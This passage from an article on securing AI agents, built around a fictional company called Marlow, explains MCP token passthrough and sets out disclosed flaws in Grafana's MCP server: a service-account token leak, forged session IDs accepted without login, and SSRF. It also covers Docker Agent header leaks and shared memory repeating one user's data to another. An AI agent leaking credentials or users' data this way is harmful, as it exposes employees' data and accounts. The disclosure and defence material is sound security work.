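Marlow could skip the exchange and have the assistant forward the employee's original token to the wiki. That token would still identify the employee to the wiki. The Model Context Protocol's guidance calls this token passthrough and forbids it.

One reason is that the wiki would have to accept a token issued for the assistant. If all of Marlow's internal services did the same, one token would work for all of them. An attacker who broke into a poorly maintained room-booking service could collect the tokens sent with employees' requests and use them at the wiki. With token exchange, the booking service receives only tokens for bookings, which the wiki rejects.

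Forwarding also makes requests harder to trace. The wiki's log may show the employee's identity but not that an MCP server forwarded the request, and the MCP server may be unable to tell its own callers apart if it can't read the token. If the server forwards tokens without checking them, someone with a stolen token can use it as a proxy to extract data. Callers who can use the same token directly with the internal service can also bypass the server's rate limits.

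The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires a server to reject any token that wasn't issued for it and to use a separate token for the service behind it. These rules are binding for servers that follow the protocol version dated 28 July 2026. But the separate token doesn't have to identify the user, so an MCP server that uses one shared account for everybody can still comply with the token rules, although the same document also requires servers to keep data from unauthorized parties. Before Marlow connects an MCP server to the wiki, it should ask whose account the server will use there.

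The Nextcloud MCP server connects agents to Nextcloud, a file-sharing platform. According to its design record, *Token Audience Validation and Security Compliance*, the server forwarded users' tokens by default. The record sets out a decision to remove every path that did this and use RFC 8693 token exchanges instead.

### Three flaws in Grafana's MCP server

Grafana is open-source software for building monitoring dashboards like Marlow's. Its MCP server lets agents query Grafana, often through a service account. In July and August 2026, researchers and the company behind Grafana disclosed three problems in the server, each of which let callers use the server's own authority.

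The July problem came from the X-Grafana-URL header, which let a caller choose which Grafana installation to query. Grafana Labs' *Grafana MCP server-side request forgery via X-Grafana-URL header* (2026) explains that an attacker without a login could use this header to steal the server's service-account token. The server attached the token to its request even when the chosen address wasn't the operator's Grafana.

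Pillar Security, an AI security company, reported the other two on 2 August. *Valid, But Never Issued* (Fogel, 2026) describes how a caller could make up a session ID in the right format and send it without any password or token. A session ID helps a server connect related requests but doesn't prove who sent them. The server accepted the made-up ID, listed its tools and ran them with the service account, without the caller ever seeing or needing the account's token.

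Fogel's other finding was an SSRF flaw. Grafana Labs' July fix had stopped the server from sending its service account token to other hosts, but the server still contacted any host the caller named and returned the response. The caller could therefore still use the server to reach hosts accessible from its network.

| Problem | What the caller controlled | What the server lent | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
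| Stolen token | Destination | Service-account token | Version 0.17.1 keeps the token from other hosts |
| No caller login | Tool and Grafana request | Use of the service account | Version 1.1.0 adds an optional login token for callers |
| SSRF | Destination, method, path, headers and body | Network position | Grafana Labs lists version 1.1.0 as fixed |

Because the caller controlled the method and headers, Fogel could also complete an exchange modelled on AWS's IMDSv2 and retrieve test credentials.

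Pillar Security ran these tests only against dummy services set up to record requests, so they show what the software allowed, not that anyone attacked a real company. The server's 1.9 million Docker Hub downloads don't measure how many installations strangers could reach. Grafana Labs' *Grafana MCP server-side request forgery via X-Grafana-URL header (grafana_api_request)* (2026) rates the SSRF flaw 9.1 out of 10. That score assumes an attacker with some basic access, but on a server without caller logins, an attacker only needed to be able to connect.

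Grafana Labs considered the caller login a security improvement, not a vulnerability fix. It released the login within hours of accepting the report but left it optional. According to Grafana Labs' *Command-line flags*, a server without the login still starts on an address that other machines can reach, but logs a security error. A future major version will not start in that configuration. The option to choose the Grafana URL is now off by default.

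Requiring callers to log in still doesn't give each user their own permissions. If Marlow's staff assistant holds the login token and serves every employee, all their requests still reach Grafana under one service account. Grafana Labs recommends that operators who let callers choose among Grafana installations put a proxy in front of the server. The proxy identifies the caller, removes any Grafana address or token the caller supplied, and adds an approved address with the matching token. An allow-list of addresses alone isn't enough because it doesn't identify callers or match tokens to addresses.

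The server can also forward a caller's own login to Grafana, which can then apply the caller's permissions. NewReleases' *github grafana/mcp-grafana v0.11.5* lists an option to forward headers such as Cookie and Authorization. This is close to the token passthrough that MCP forbids. The new caller login also uses the Authorization header, but for a different token, so the server won't start if an operator configures both uses.

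Forwarding could also mix up users' connections. The server reused cached connections to Grafana, and according to NewReleases' *github grafana/mcp-grafana v0.12.0*, the release added the forwarded headers to the cache key "to prevent cross-user cache collisions". Before that change, one user's request could presumably have gone out on a connection set up with another user's login.

### An operator's token and a user's URL

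Docker Agent's fetch tool can leak a shared credential through an ordinary request. An operator can configure static headers, which the tool adds to every request. Marlow might use one to send its wiki token so that the assistant can read wiki pages. But if a visitor asks the assistant to summarize a page on the visitor's own server, the tool sends the token there too, and the visitor can read it in the server's log.

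Docker has removed one route for such leaks. If a page redirects the tool to a different host, the tool drops all the operator's headers before following the redirect. This doesn't help when the user types the outside address, because there is no redirect. Docker therefore advises operators to pair credential headers with allowed_domains, the list of hosts the tool may contact. If Marlow lists only the wiki, the tool rejects a request to the visitor's server before sending anything.

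The entry should name the wiki's own host. Listing marlow.internal would let users send the wiki token to any machine in that domain, including a forgotten test server. Marlow would also need to turn on allow_private_ips.

The allow-list protects the token from outsiders, but everyone who can message the agent still reads the wiki through the same account. Another Docker Agent tool, which calls services from a machine-readable description of their API, is better suited to separating users. According to Docker's *OpenAPI Tool*, a header can take its value from the caller's incoming request when Docker Agent runs as a server. Marlow could put a program in front of the agent to perform the token exchange and supply a token for the wiki. If the agent instead copied the header from the user's browser, it would forward an unchanged token or, worse, a name the user had made up.

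This tool also sends its headers when it downloads the API description. If Marlow stored the description on an outside server, that server would receive the employee's token.

### Where identity doesn't help

A service that requires no login, such as Marlow's dashboard, doesn't check any proof of identity it receives. Marlow could put a proxy that requires a login in front of the dashboard, as many companies do for old internal tools, and block every other route to it. Marlow can't add user accounts to the cloud metadata service, which identifies only the machine, so it should block the agent's access to that service.

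Answers can also leak through shared memory after the wiki has correctly allowed a read. If the agent saves a summary of the salary review for a personnel manager and later repeats it to another employee, the wiki's log shows only the manager's legitimate read. Docker's *Tool Configuration* lists a persistent memory tool and a task database that all sessions share. This suits a single user, but an operator with several users should check whether one user's saved information can appear in another's chat. Marlow could store each employee's memory under the user ID from the verified token, as the Model Context Protocol recommends for state handles.

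### Standards for agent identity in 2026

Token exchange is an established standard, but companies have not yet agreed on how services should identify agents and the people they act for in a format that all their software can read.

The most advanced proposal is the draft by Kasselman and colleagues, who work at companies including AWS, Okta and OpenAI. It treats an agent as a workload, a running program that needs its own identifier and short-lived credentials, and it combines existing standards instead of defining a new protocol. When an agent acts for a user, services should use the user's identity in their decisions and record it in their logs. The draft calls static API keys "an antipattern for agent identity" because they last too long and don't show who is using them, which is also true of Marlow's shared wiki token.

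By 9 September 2026, the workload identity group at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes internet standards, had adopted the draft by Kasselman and colleagues and replaced it with its own version. Adoption means that the group has agreed to develop the text, which can still change considerably and may never become a standard.

Other drafts address narrower gaps. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) notes that the act field exists but different kinds of tokens have no consistent way to describe a delegated agent. *OAuth Profile for Delegated AI Agent Authorization* (Kumar, 2026) combines user consent with exchanges that narrow an agent's authority. *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026), written at Anthropic, covers platforms that host many agents for each customer. It gives every agent its own identifier, which a service can use to identify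 the calling agent but not, by itself, the person who made the request.

*OAuth 2.0 Extension* (Dissanayaka and Senarath, 2025), an IETF Internet-Draft, proposed naming the specific agent when asking for the user's consent, so that an employee could approve the staff assistant without approving every program the company runs. Anyone can submit an Internet-Draft, and many expire, as this one did six months after its last revision in August 2025.

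Marlow can protect its wiki without waiting for these drafts. It controls the chat software, the login system and the wiki, so its engineers can decide what each field in a token means. They are more likely to need a common standard for the supplier's stock system, because the supplier would have to understand Marlow's tokens and trust Marlow's login system to identify the right employee.
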